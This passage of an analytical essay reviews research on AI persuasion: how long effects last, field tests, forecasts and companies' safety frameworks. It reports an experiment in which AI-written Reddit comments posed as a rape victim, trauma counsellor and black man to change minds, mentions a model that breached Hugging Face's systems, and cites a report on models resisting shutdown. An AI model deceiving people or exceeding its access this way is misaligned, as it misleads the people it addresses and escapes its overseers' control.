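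The third explanation would also undermine a reassuring interpretation of this research. *Language models are persuasive*, an online essay about the 2025 experiments, argues that AI has no "Words of Power" and persuades as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. The 2026 study supports the claim that AI has no such words, since AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed. But AI's use of evidence and arguments is less reassuring, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners could hardly tell them apart.

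### How much more speed could add

If making more claims does persuade people more, we can roughly calculate how much more persuasive AI could become by writing as fast as people can read. This calculation isn't from the study.

Going from 12 claims to 37 means doubling the number about 1.62 times, and it went with a gain of 4.2 points. That is 4.2 / 1.62, or about 2.6 points per doubling. AI wrote 294 words in each of about 6.5 replies, or 1,911 words in a conversation of about 14 minutes. The average is about 137 words a minute. Suppose people can read silently at 240 words a minute. Sending text as fast as they could read it would multiply the number of words by 1.75, which is 0.81 doublings, so the further gain is

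0.81 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 points.

This calculation assumes that people read the whole time, that the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, and that each doubling keeps adding the same amount beyond 37 claims. It also uses the typical length of all the persuasive conversations for those with AI. Given the uncertainty in the 4.2 points alone, the gain could be from 1.4 to 2.8. The table shows how the answer depends on some of the other assumptions.

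| Assumption | Further gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| People read for all 14 minutes at 240 words a minute | 2.1 |
| They read at 300 words a minute | 2.9 |
| They spend a third of the time writing their own messages | 0.6 |
| AI packs in claims as densely as the restricted version did | 4.2 |
| The conversation lasts twice as long | 4.7 |

The fourth row is possible because the restricted AI made about one claim every 29 words, while the unrestricted AI made one every 52. A model could therefore make more claims without giving people more to read, though they might not absorb them all. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. Here, 25 extra claims were associated with 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points each, which suggests that each additional claim adds less.

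This limits only what AI can gain from speed. A better persuader could get around it by choosing better claims, returning the next day with new arguments, or earning enough trust that people accept its claims without much evidence. But the calculation suggests that simply producing more text won't make AI several times more persuasive in a single conversation, so larger gains would have to come from what it writes.

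### Whether the lead would survive in other settings

Conversation by voice could help humans more than AI. The debaters typed only about 34 words a minute, and most people talk several times faster. An AI would have to speak slowly enough for listeners to follow, so it would lose most of its speed advantage. If that advantage explains its lead in persuasion, the lead could shrink or disappear.

People talking in person can also influence each other through cues such as tone and facial expression, but these may add less than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

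Some features of the chat program may have slowed the human persuaders more than real life would. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI, and prevented them from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who answers the same objection every day could normally paste in a prepared response, which would remove much of the delay, though someone would still have to write good answers beforehand.

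All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a family doctor may need only one sentence to change someone's mind, because the listener already trusts them. Out-persuading a champion debater whom the listener has never met doesn't show that AI could out-persuade that friend or doctor.

The listeners were paid volunteers with little reason to leave, and nothing important depended on their answers. People might pay less attention to 37 claims about housing policy if the claims arrived uninvited on their phones. This would make any persuader less effective, but it could hurt AI more, because AI's advantage depends on people reading long messages.

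Linch accepts that AI beats experts in these experiments but estimates that its overall persuasive ability is still somewhere between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional persuader. The estimate covers persuasion in a much broader sense, including building relationships, capturing attention and spreading new ideologies. Linch bases it partly on the impression that AI has less influence in the real world than its laboratory results would suggest. Both conclusions can be true, because an AI can be better than a champion debater at a 14-minute text exchange and still be worse than an average salesperson at getting a customer to agree to a meeting, trust the seller and sign a contract.

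## How long effects last and what happens outside the laboratory

A campaign needs voters to stay convinced until election day, but most experiments measure the opinions of paid participants within minutes of their conversation with an AI. Both the short delay and the payment could make AI look more influential than it is.

### What remains after weeks and months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had discussed policies with AI or human persuaders five to ten months earlier (typically ten), and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over humans had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

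People in the fundraising experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, though the charity kept the money from the first one.

The team hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance. But similar shares of the AI and human groups came back in the policy studies, and AI's lead remained after checks for bias from people dropping out. A difference that is still there ten months later is also unlikely to come from people just telling researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, which is an old doubt about these experiments.

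In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues ran around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, which raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of that effect, at most 1 point, remained a month later. A similar experiment in Massachusetts, on legalising psychedelic drugs, produced shifts of 10 points or more, perhaps because most voters know far less about a ballot measure on psychedelics than about presidential candidates.

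| Subject | Persuader | Time until follow-up | Share of effect remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British policies (2025) | AI | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Election candidates | AI | 1 month | About a third |
| British policies (2026) | AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| British policies (2026) | Humans | 5–10 months | 5%, possibly none |

These figures suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to 0.13 points after five months and to about a thousandth of a point after ten, but the effect in the follow-up was 1.9 points. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different AI models and different policies.

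The best-known evidence of lasting change comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, GPT-4 Turbo argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence that answered each person's own reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

In 2026, *Science*, which published the paper, issued a formal warning about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say their corrected analysis gives essentially the same results. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy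 theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own. There is less evidence for the effect at two months than for the immediate effect, because only the first of the paper's two studies, with 748 people after the correction, included a two-month follow-up.

Newer experiments by some of the same researchers had mixed results. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that they tested a chatbot on 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations of about seven minutes lowered people's confidence in their theories by about 7 points out of 100. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden, compared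 with other participants. If half the other participants believed this, about a third of the chatbot group did. A similar follow-up in the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because these beliefs often depend on particular claims. Someone who learns that a key claim is false may have no reason to return to the theory, while someone with a new opinion on housing policy keeps hearing arguments against it.

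### What repeated conversations could add up to

A company or campaign doesn't have to stop at one conversation. Suppose each conversation adds *a* points to the effect, and a share *d* of the total fades before the next one. The effect stops growing when the amount that fades between conversations equals the amount the next one adds. If E is the effect straight after a conversation, this happens when

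d × E = a, so E = a / d.

Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each conversation adds 10 points, and 60% of the effect fades before the next, which is close to the one-month results. The effect is 10 points after the first conversation, then 14, 15.6 and 16.2, and it levels off at 10 / 0.6, or 16.7. At that level, it still falls to 6.7 just before each new conversation. In this example, years of monthly conversations have hardly more effect than the first four.

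When conversations are more frequent, the effect has less time to fade between them. At the same rate, about 19% of the effect fades in a week and 3% in a day, so the steady level is 53 points with weekly conversations and 337 points with daily ones. A shift of 337 points is impossible on a 100-point scale, so something in the model must be wrong.

The least tested assumption is that every conversation adds the same amount. If each one instead closed a fifth of the gap between the person's current view and full agreement, someone who starts at 50 would still move 10 points the first time, but less each time after that.

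| Frequency | Steady effect if each conversation adds 10 points | Steady effect if each closes a fifth of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| Weekly | 53 | 28 |
| Daily | 337 | 45 |

The second version keeps the person's rating within the scale, but daily conversations still bring them close to full agreement. Real people might move much less, because a persuader may run out of good arguments and listeners may grow suspicious. In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question. But people might move more if they have come to trust a chatbot that has been useful for months. Participants in the 2026 policy experiments could have several conversations, but each one within a study was about a different issue, so the results don't show which is more likely.

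The model also assumes that all of the effect fades at the same rate, which the follow-up results contradict. If 1.9 points of each conversation's effect lasted all year and added up, twelve monthly conversations would leave a shift of about 23 points, even if the rest faded. The uncertainty in the 1.9 points alone means the shift could be anywhere from 5 to 40 points.

### Using a chatbot for weeks

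To test the model, researchers would have to randomly assign people to have many or few conversations on the same subject, then measure their opinions for weeks afterwards. Most long trials of chatbots so far have been about wellbeing. In a 2025 trial, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation.

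In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more reported greater loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. The trial didn't randomise how much people used it, so it can't show that heavy use caused any of this. Lonely people may instead use it more. The researchers also didn't have ChatGPT try to change anyone's mind.

Still, the finding is relevant to persuasion because someone who depends on a chatbot and sees few other people is easy for the chatbot to reach and has fewer chances to hear that it is wrong. Allan Brooks was in a similar position until he asked a different chatbot about his supposed mathematical discovery.

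### Getting people to listen

Simon considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. In most experiments, the researchers already have the participants' attention, but a campaign has to get it from every voter. Suppose a campaign's AI sends a message to a million people. If 5% reply, and one in five of those stays for a full conversation, 10,000 people hear the whole case. If each moves 13 points, the average shift across the million is 0.13 points.

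Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise that average to 0.26 points, while getting half of the million people to have the conversation would raise it to 6.5. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Ben Tappin, one of their team, which found that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A modestly persuasive source with a huge audience can therefore have more influence than a very persuasive one that reaches few people.

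Once a conversation has started, keeping people in it may be easier than critics expect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, participants could leave after two exchanges and receive their full fee, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. However, they had signed up for a paid survey, and the UK AI Security Institute says in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear whether others would talk for that long voluntarily. Even people who might benefit are hard to recruit. According to New Atlas, the researchers behind the conspiracy chatbot see getting people to engage with it as the main challenge.

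The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI saves. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching the voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign would welcome that saving, but it is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a message.

Login and identity checks keep some persuaders from reaching their targets, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect such barriers to grow as AI becomes more powerful. But these barriers don't keep general-purpose assistants from reaching people, because users start the conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. The companies that run these assistants therefore have much less trouble getting access and attention than a campaign or a fraudster does.

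### What campaigns achieve

Political scientists have measured the effects of real campaigns for decades, and they are small. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American elections with nine new ones. Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Early contact could also have an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before election day. Vargiu and Nai, citing the same study, give a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point for the shift from political advertising.

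The results of the American AI experiment are closer to this than they first appear. The immediate effect was larger than typical advertising's, but after a month it had shrunk to about one point on a rating scale, and a small change in a rating often doesn't change a vote.

But conversation can have lasting effects outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers durably changed people's attitudes, for example towards transgender people, in long doorstep conversations. Those canvassers were discussing attitudes, not seeking votes for a candidate in the last weeks of an election. An AI might likewise be much more persuasive on a neglected issue than in a presidential race.

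Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with the public. Their use of AI doesn't show that the messages work. To find out, a campaign would have to leave a random part of its contact list unmessaged and compare how the two groups voted. If voters were split about evenly between two candidates, the campaign would need to know how about 39,000 people in each group voted to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. For a half-point difference, it would need about 157,000 in each group. Most campaigns have little reason to spend money on such a test, which partly explains why there is so much more laboratory evidence about AI than field evidence.

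### The Reddit experiment

Researchers in Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used anonymous accounts to post AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit comments that change their mind. Linch reports that these accounts were at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

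The experiment is the closest thing to a field test of AI persuasion on strangers, but its result is hard to interpret. The researchers never published a full paper that others could check. People on the forum have asked to have their minds changed, and a commenter on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that such people may respond especially well to careful arguments. They may also credit a comment out of courtesy, and the credit doesn't show how far their opinion moved or for how long.

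An account could rank above 98% of other users and still fail to persuade people most of the time, because many users comment casually and most of them rarely change anyone's mind. The false identities also gave the AI an advantage that honest users lacked. A human who invented a suitable life story for every argument might have done better too.

### Whether experiments exaggerate or understate

Linch puts more weight on AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than on its success in experiments, because the experiments test narrow tasks under contrived conditions. Simon's doubts are mainly about attention and how firmly people hold their existing views. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside the laboratory hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

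But a lack of visible influence is weak evidence that AI is bad at persuasion. In the example of the million messages, an AI as good as the one in the 2026 experiments moved average opinion by 0.13 points, too small a change to show up in an opinion poll. Visible influence depends on an AI's skill multiplied by its reach, so a very persuasive AI could go unnoticed if it reaches few people. Its reach could grow quickly if people come to rely on AI assistants for news and advice.

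Experiments can understate AI's abilities too. Linch compares the Reddit result with an OpenAI test in which paid raters judged written arguments in the style of the same forum and placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers. On a bell curve, the Reddit result, at the 98th percentile, is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. Linch takes this as a sign that laboratory tests don't bring out everything a model can do. But the two tests measured different things, since OpenAI's raters judged how good an argument was, while the Reddit experiment counted people who said an argument had changed their mind.

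Linch's point about ethics is more convincing. University researchers can't let an AI lie freely, pose as someone's friend or threaten them, as a criminal could. Experiments also lag behind the newest models. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the voter experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and such warnings can weaken persuasion considerably.

Experiments also don't account for what people would otherwise have been doing. They usually compare AI with a neutral chat, but in a real campaign a conversation with AI may replace one with a volunteer. Based on the follow-up figures, using AI in place of a human persuader would add 5.6 points at first and 1.5 points months later, compared with 12.9 and 1.9 points when AI replaces a neutral chat. The larger figures would apply if the AI replaced an evening of television without any political content.

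### When persuaders compete

If both sides of a dispute have equally good AI, their efforts may cancel out. Suppose each side talks to the same voter once a month, half a month apart, and each conversation moves the voter 10 points. If the effects fade at the rate in the earlier example, the voter ends up swinging between 6 points towards one side and 6 points towards the other. Neither side gains anything over the year, but on any given day the side that spoke last is ahead, so timing could still decide a close election.

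Pressure from one side can also provoke pressure from the other. One writer opened a market on a play-money prediction site, promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and invited users to talk them into "yes". People who had bet on either side lobbied the writer for a month with arguments, bribes and threats. The writer concluded that each side pushed harder when the other did.

The "yes" side eventually won, though, after about $4,000 in pledges to charity and a personal appeal from one user. The writer had put the probability of holding out at about 80%. So even strong pressure from both sides didn't produce a draw. The bets also gave each side a reason to respond, and both could see much of what the other was offering. Many situations lack these conditions, and in some, pressure attracts more pressure in the same direction. When friends urge someone to have a drink, for example, others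 tend to join in.

Competition limits persuasion best when people hear from both sides. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a debate in which one person argued that society, unlike software, adapts to new forms of attack and resists them. The essay replies that dictators have taken over countries despite such resistance, and that whoever controls a leading AI company's models can reach almost a billion people through its chatbot. The example of dictators is weak evidence about persuasion, because they also used force. The point about chatbots is stronger, because if most voters get their advice from one assistant, its owner can speak to them every day, while a rival must first find a way to reach them.

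Equal access to AI wouldn't solve this because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a company that rents its model to both campaigns can still favor one by deciding which positions the model will argue for. But if persuasive AI becomes cheap and several companies sell it, small charities and local groups could compete with much richer opponents.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, another online essay, suggests that people who fear manipulation by rival AIs might also deliberately limit themselves and their children to content that fits their existing ideology. Each group would then be harder for outsiders to manipulate, but more exposed to whoever controls its own sources.

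Many persuaders face no opposition. Two parties may compete for a vote, but when a fraudster spends weeks persuading someone to move their savings, usually nobody else is arguing against it. The conversation is private, so a relative or bank that would object may not find out until the money has gone.

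## What forecasts say

A useful forecast of AI persuasion specifies a task, a date and a way to check the result. Most published predictions lack at least one of these. Forecasters assigned probabilities to one question that had all three, but OpenAI then stopped publishing the rating needed to resolve it.

### Predictions that are hard to check

Sam Altman made the best-known prediction on 25 October 2023, when he wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). He didn't say when this would happen or which kind of persuasion he meant.

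Read narrowly, his prediction has held so far. AI is more persuasive than the experts researchers have tested in text conversations with strangers about policy, and no AI is yet better than people at everything. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 462*, calls the persuasion results definitive, though he co-founded Anthropic, whose models were among the strongest persuaders in the study. But computers have beaten people at single tasks, such as chess, for decades. If superhuman persuasion means outperforming the best salespeople, negotiators and leaders at their own jobs, nobody has shown it, and the prediction is still open.

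Some sceptics expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. Our ancestors depended on persuading each other and had little use for proofs, so evolution may have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics. AI's victory over champion debaters is evidence against this view, but only partly, because AI only tied with the coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. The best humans may therefore already choose their words about as well as AI does.

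According to the summary of an October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman worries more about AI that persuades people by accident than about AI that tries to take over.

Two earlier essays also raised the possibility that persuasive AI would arrive early. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI tools for changing minds could badly damage public reasoning before anyone built AI with general intelligence. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explored similar risks in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). AI did become good at persuasion early, but neither essay included a way to measure damage to public reasoning, so that part of the argument can't be graded.

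Kokotajlo gave dates for some of his expectations in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a year-by-year story in which AI-powered propaganda and censorship help divide the internet into rival ideological territories. China and Russia do restrict what their citizens see, and many Western users prefer sources that share their politics, but these divisions began before modern chatbots, and nobody has measured how much AI has deepened them.

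The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that the use of AI for manipulation may increase as the technology improves, but does not estimate by how much or when.

### Probabilities from forecasters

No large expert panel appears to have forecast how persuasive AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, but the first three rounds of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covered general progress in AI, scientific discovery and the adoption of AI. The "persuasion" in the institute's 2022 "Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament" refers to its aim of seeing whether the 169 participants could persuade each other to change their forecasts, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains.

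AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes the closest thing to a real forecast, a survey of 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey concerned the ratings OpenAI gave its own models under its 2023 safety framework. OpenAI rated each model's persuasiveness as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and had rated its o1-preview model Medium. A High model would be roughly as persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a whole country. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to manipulation without limit.

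AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would report a model with a risk level of High or above, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers for persuasion and the three other risks.

| Risk | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
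| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Ability to act autonomously | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

Two groups on the forecasting site Metaculus gave almost the same probability for persuasion. Eight people gave 40% on the question *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, and ten gave 41% in February 2025 on a copy of the question that a Harvard student group contributed. These groups are tiny, and their members may have seen the survey, so the agreement adds little evidence.

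The 40% figure can't be graded, even against the contests with experts, because nobody has tested whether an AI can change opinion across a country. The question was also about what a company would announce, which depends on its incentives as well as its technology. The respondents were an unusual group who came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

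The same people forecast some other things well. They expected the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, to rise from 2% to 40% during 2025, and it reached 40.7%. They expected 1.1 on a test of AI research tasks, and the result was 1.13. They could extrapolate from earlier scores on these tests and check their forecasts later. Persuasion has no comparable series of scores, because researchers keep changing the issues, formats and participants. The successor survey, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, lists benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion as its main subjects.

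### Forethought's estimate of present ability

Before forecasting how AI persuasion will grow, it helps to know where it is now. Linch's October 2026 article for Forethought sets out four levels:

- an ordinary person
- an ordinary professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating
- the best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking to voters in person
- persuasion that is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways

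Linch puts present AI between the first two levels, with moderate uncertainty. That is far below what the laboratory results might suggest, mainly because the estimate also covers many skills besides argument, such as building relationships and capturing attention. If persuasion consisted of ten equally important skills, an AI could beat every human expert at two of them and still rank below an ordinary professional overall because it was mediocre at the other eight.

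The estimate also relies heavily on AI's apparently modest influence in the world, which depends on its access to people as well as its skill. It is therefore a reasonable judgement of how much AI influences people now, but it may understate how much AI could influence them with better access.

The estimate describes one moment and doesn't give a rate of growth. Linch tentatively thinks that 2026 models are somewhat more persuasive than earlier ones, but considers persuasion much less well understood than AI's abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

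### Steady growth from diminishing returns

The experiments on model size suggest that persuasiveness grows with the logarithm of computation. If each tenfold increase in computation adds *b* points, multiplying computation by *F* adds

gain = b × log₁₀(F).

The computation used to train the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year. Since log₁₀(5) is about 0.7, the gain is about 0.7*b* points a year. The gain is constant because computation grows by the same factor each year.

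Hackenburg and colleagues estimated *b* at 1.59 points in 2025, which gives a gain of 1.1 points a year, or 5.6 points over five years. Each year's gain takes five times as much computation as the last, so returns diminish, but the predicted persuasiveness never levels off.

AI's gains in persuasiveness would slow if training computation grew more slowly. If a training run costs £200 million today and computation grows fivefold each year at a constant price, a run would cost £625 billion in five years. Cheaper chips would reduce that cost, but ten years of such growth would still require nearly ten million times today's computation. If computation only doubled each year, the annual gain would fall to 0.3*b*, or about 0.5 points.

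The calculation is also uncertain at the start, because the 95% interval for *b* gives a gain of 0.7 to 1.5 points a year. For models post-trained by their developers, the best estimate is a gain of only 0.2 points a year, and the interval runs from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.3. The calculation leaves out improvements in post-training, which could add more than computation does.

### An S-shaped curve and a series of steps

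If there is a limit to how far people can be manipulated, an S-shaped curve may describe AI's progress better than a logarithmic one. AI's ability to manipulate people would grow slowly at first, then faster, then level off near the limit. Growth would be fastest halfway to the limit, so an AI's recent progress at that point would give no sign that a limit exists.

Persuasiveness could also rise in steps, staying roughly level until developers find a new training method or a new channel for reaching people, and then jumping. Both kinds of jump have happened. Switching GPT-4.5 from a single message to a conversation added 3.6 points, and the newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. Each gain equals about three years of growth at 1.1 points a year.

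Some people expect the next jump in AI persuasion to come from moving beyond text. One argument in the discussion of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is that AI can already produce images, video and sound, which may affect people in ways they don't notice. Another is that a likeable AI wouldn't need to persuade a hostile politician itself, because it could win the loyalty of talented people who would do so for it. In the studies of political messages described earlier, video was only slightly more persuasive than text, which is a reason to doubt that a new format alone would add much. Loyal human helpers could make more difference, because they have relationships that the AI lacks.

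If the gains from each new method follow an S-shaped curve, and another method arrives just as those gains run out, the total can look like steady growth for years. A forecast of continued growth then depends on whether developers will keep finding new methods, which forecasters can't learn by fitting a curve to past results.

### Why present data can't separate the curves

Suppose AI moves people by 10 points today. In the logarithmic version of this invented example, it gains 1.1 points a year. In the S-shaped version, there is a ceiling of 20 points and the effect after *t* years is

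effect = 20 / (1 + e^(−0.22t)),

which starts with the same rate of growth. In the stepwise version, the effect jumps by 2.2 points in year 2 and by 6 points in year 8.

| Year | Logarithmic | S-shaped | Stepwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

In year 2, the logarithmic and S-shaped curves differ by only 0.03 points. With the 20-point spread from the town-centre example, researchers would need about five million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need about 26,000 per group to detect the difference in year 5, and about 700 in year 10. The S-shaped and stepwise curves are almost level in year 10, but AI following the S-shaped curve has little left to gain, while AI following the stepwise curve may jump again.

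Researchers wouldn't know the starting rate exactly either. At 0.7 to 1.5 points a year, the gain over five years could be anywhere from 4 to 7 points. That range is much wider than the half-point gap between the first two curves in year 5, so researchers could tell the curves apart only after a clear bend or jump.

The example also assumes that researchers repeat the same test every year, which they haven't done. Linch cites a 2024 test by Anthropic that found Claude 3 about as persuasive as human writers. Much of the apparently rapid growth from parity in 2024 to a clear AI lead in 2026 could come from the switch to live conversation.

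Measured persuasion could also level off while AI is still improving, because opinion scales have a maximum score. Tests that leave room for very large effects, such as requests for larger sums of money, would delay this.

### Observations that would favour each curve

Researchers could learn more by repeating the same test on each generation of models and including the same old model every time for comparison.

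| Observation | What it would favour |
| --- | --- |
| Each new generation of models adds a point or more | Continued growth |
| AI writing at human speed and length pulls clearly ahead of coached debaters | Continued growth, through better content instead of more of it |
| Immediate shifts in opinion stay level, but more of the effect remains after months | Continued growth in lasting influence |
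| Models from several companies, trained in different ways, stall at the same level with room left on the scale | A plateau, and perhaps a ceiling in people |
| More data from conversations stops improving the choice of replies | A plateau for that training method |
| A level period ends when AI gains long-term memory or realistic video | Growth in steps |

The second row is especially useful because writing faster could add only about 2 more points, by the earlier calculation from reading speed.

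A single disappointing model shouldn't count as evidence of a plateau, because the instructions it was given may explain the result, as they did with GPT-5. A stall would be more convincing if it lasted several generations while the same models kept improving at other tasks.

### How AI companies treat the risk

AI companies could run a repeated test more easily than university researchers, since they have the models before release and can try different training methods. Whether they do depends partly on whether they treat manipulation as a serious risk in their safety rules.

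OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only dangers that could cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to bring about without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion doesn't meet all these criteria, but didn't say which ones it fails.

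The argument is strongest on the last criterion, because most shifts in opinion fade and other people can answer false claims. Fraud made easier by AI could cost people enormous sums, but the losses would build up gradually. The argument that persuasion isn't measurable is weaker, because randomised experiments can measure some kinds directly.

OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies. It bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions investigations of influence operations and restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. These policies may prevent some misuse, but they don't replace the old ratings, which gave outsiders some indication of whether each new model was more persuasive than the last.

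Fortune (2025) reported that critics highlighted the removal of persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept it on the secondary list, which is for dangers that need more research before the company can track them. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

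OpenAI is revising the framework again. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company announced the rewrite in August 2026 after one of its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes it described concern monitoring, security and training safeguards. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September about a model with dangerous cybersecurity abilities, still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

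Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result.

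If a model reached the level, Google would have to document that its safeguards were adequate before releasing it publicly. In making that case, Google could consider whether rival models already have the same ability with weaker safeguards. Google also recommends protecting the model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It rejects more expensive security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. These reasons resemble OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, but OpenAI dropped the category, whereas Google kept it with lighter protection.

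Google calls its threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The definition includes no number, so someone at Google has to decide what counts as a substantial change in belief. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for tracking manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), and Google DeepMind (2026) presented the study by Akbulut and colleagues alongside the threshold. But the stakes in that study were small, so it takes judgement to decide whether the same abilities would cause severe harm outside the laboratory. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the whole framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

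### What European rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess for their most capable models, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, and mentions long conversations and personalised targeting as possible means.

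The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it. Each company still decides what level of risk is unacceptable, so the code doesn't give forecasters the common measure they lack.

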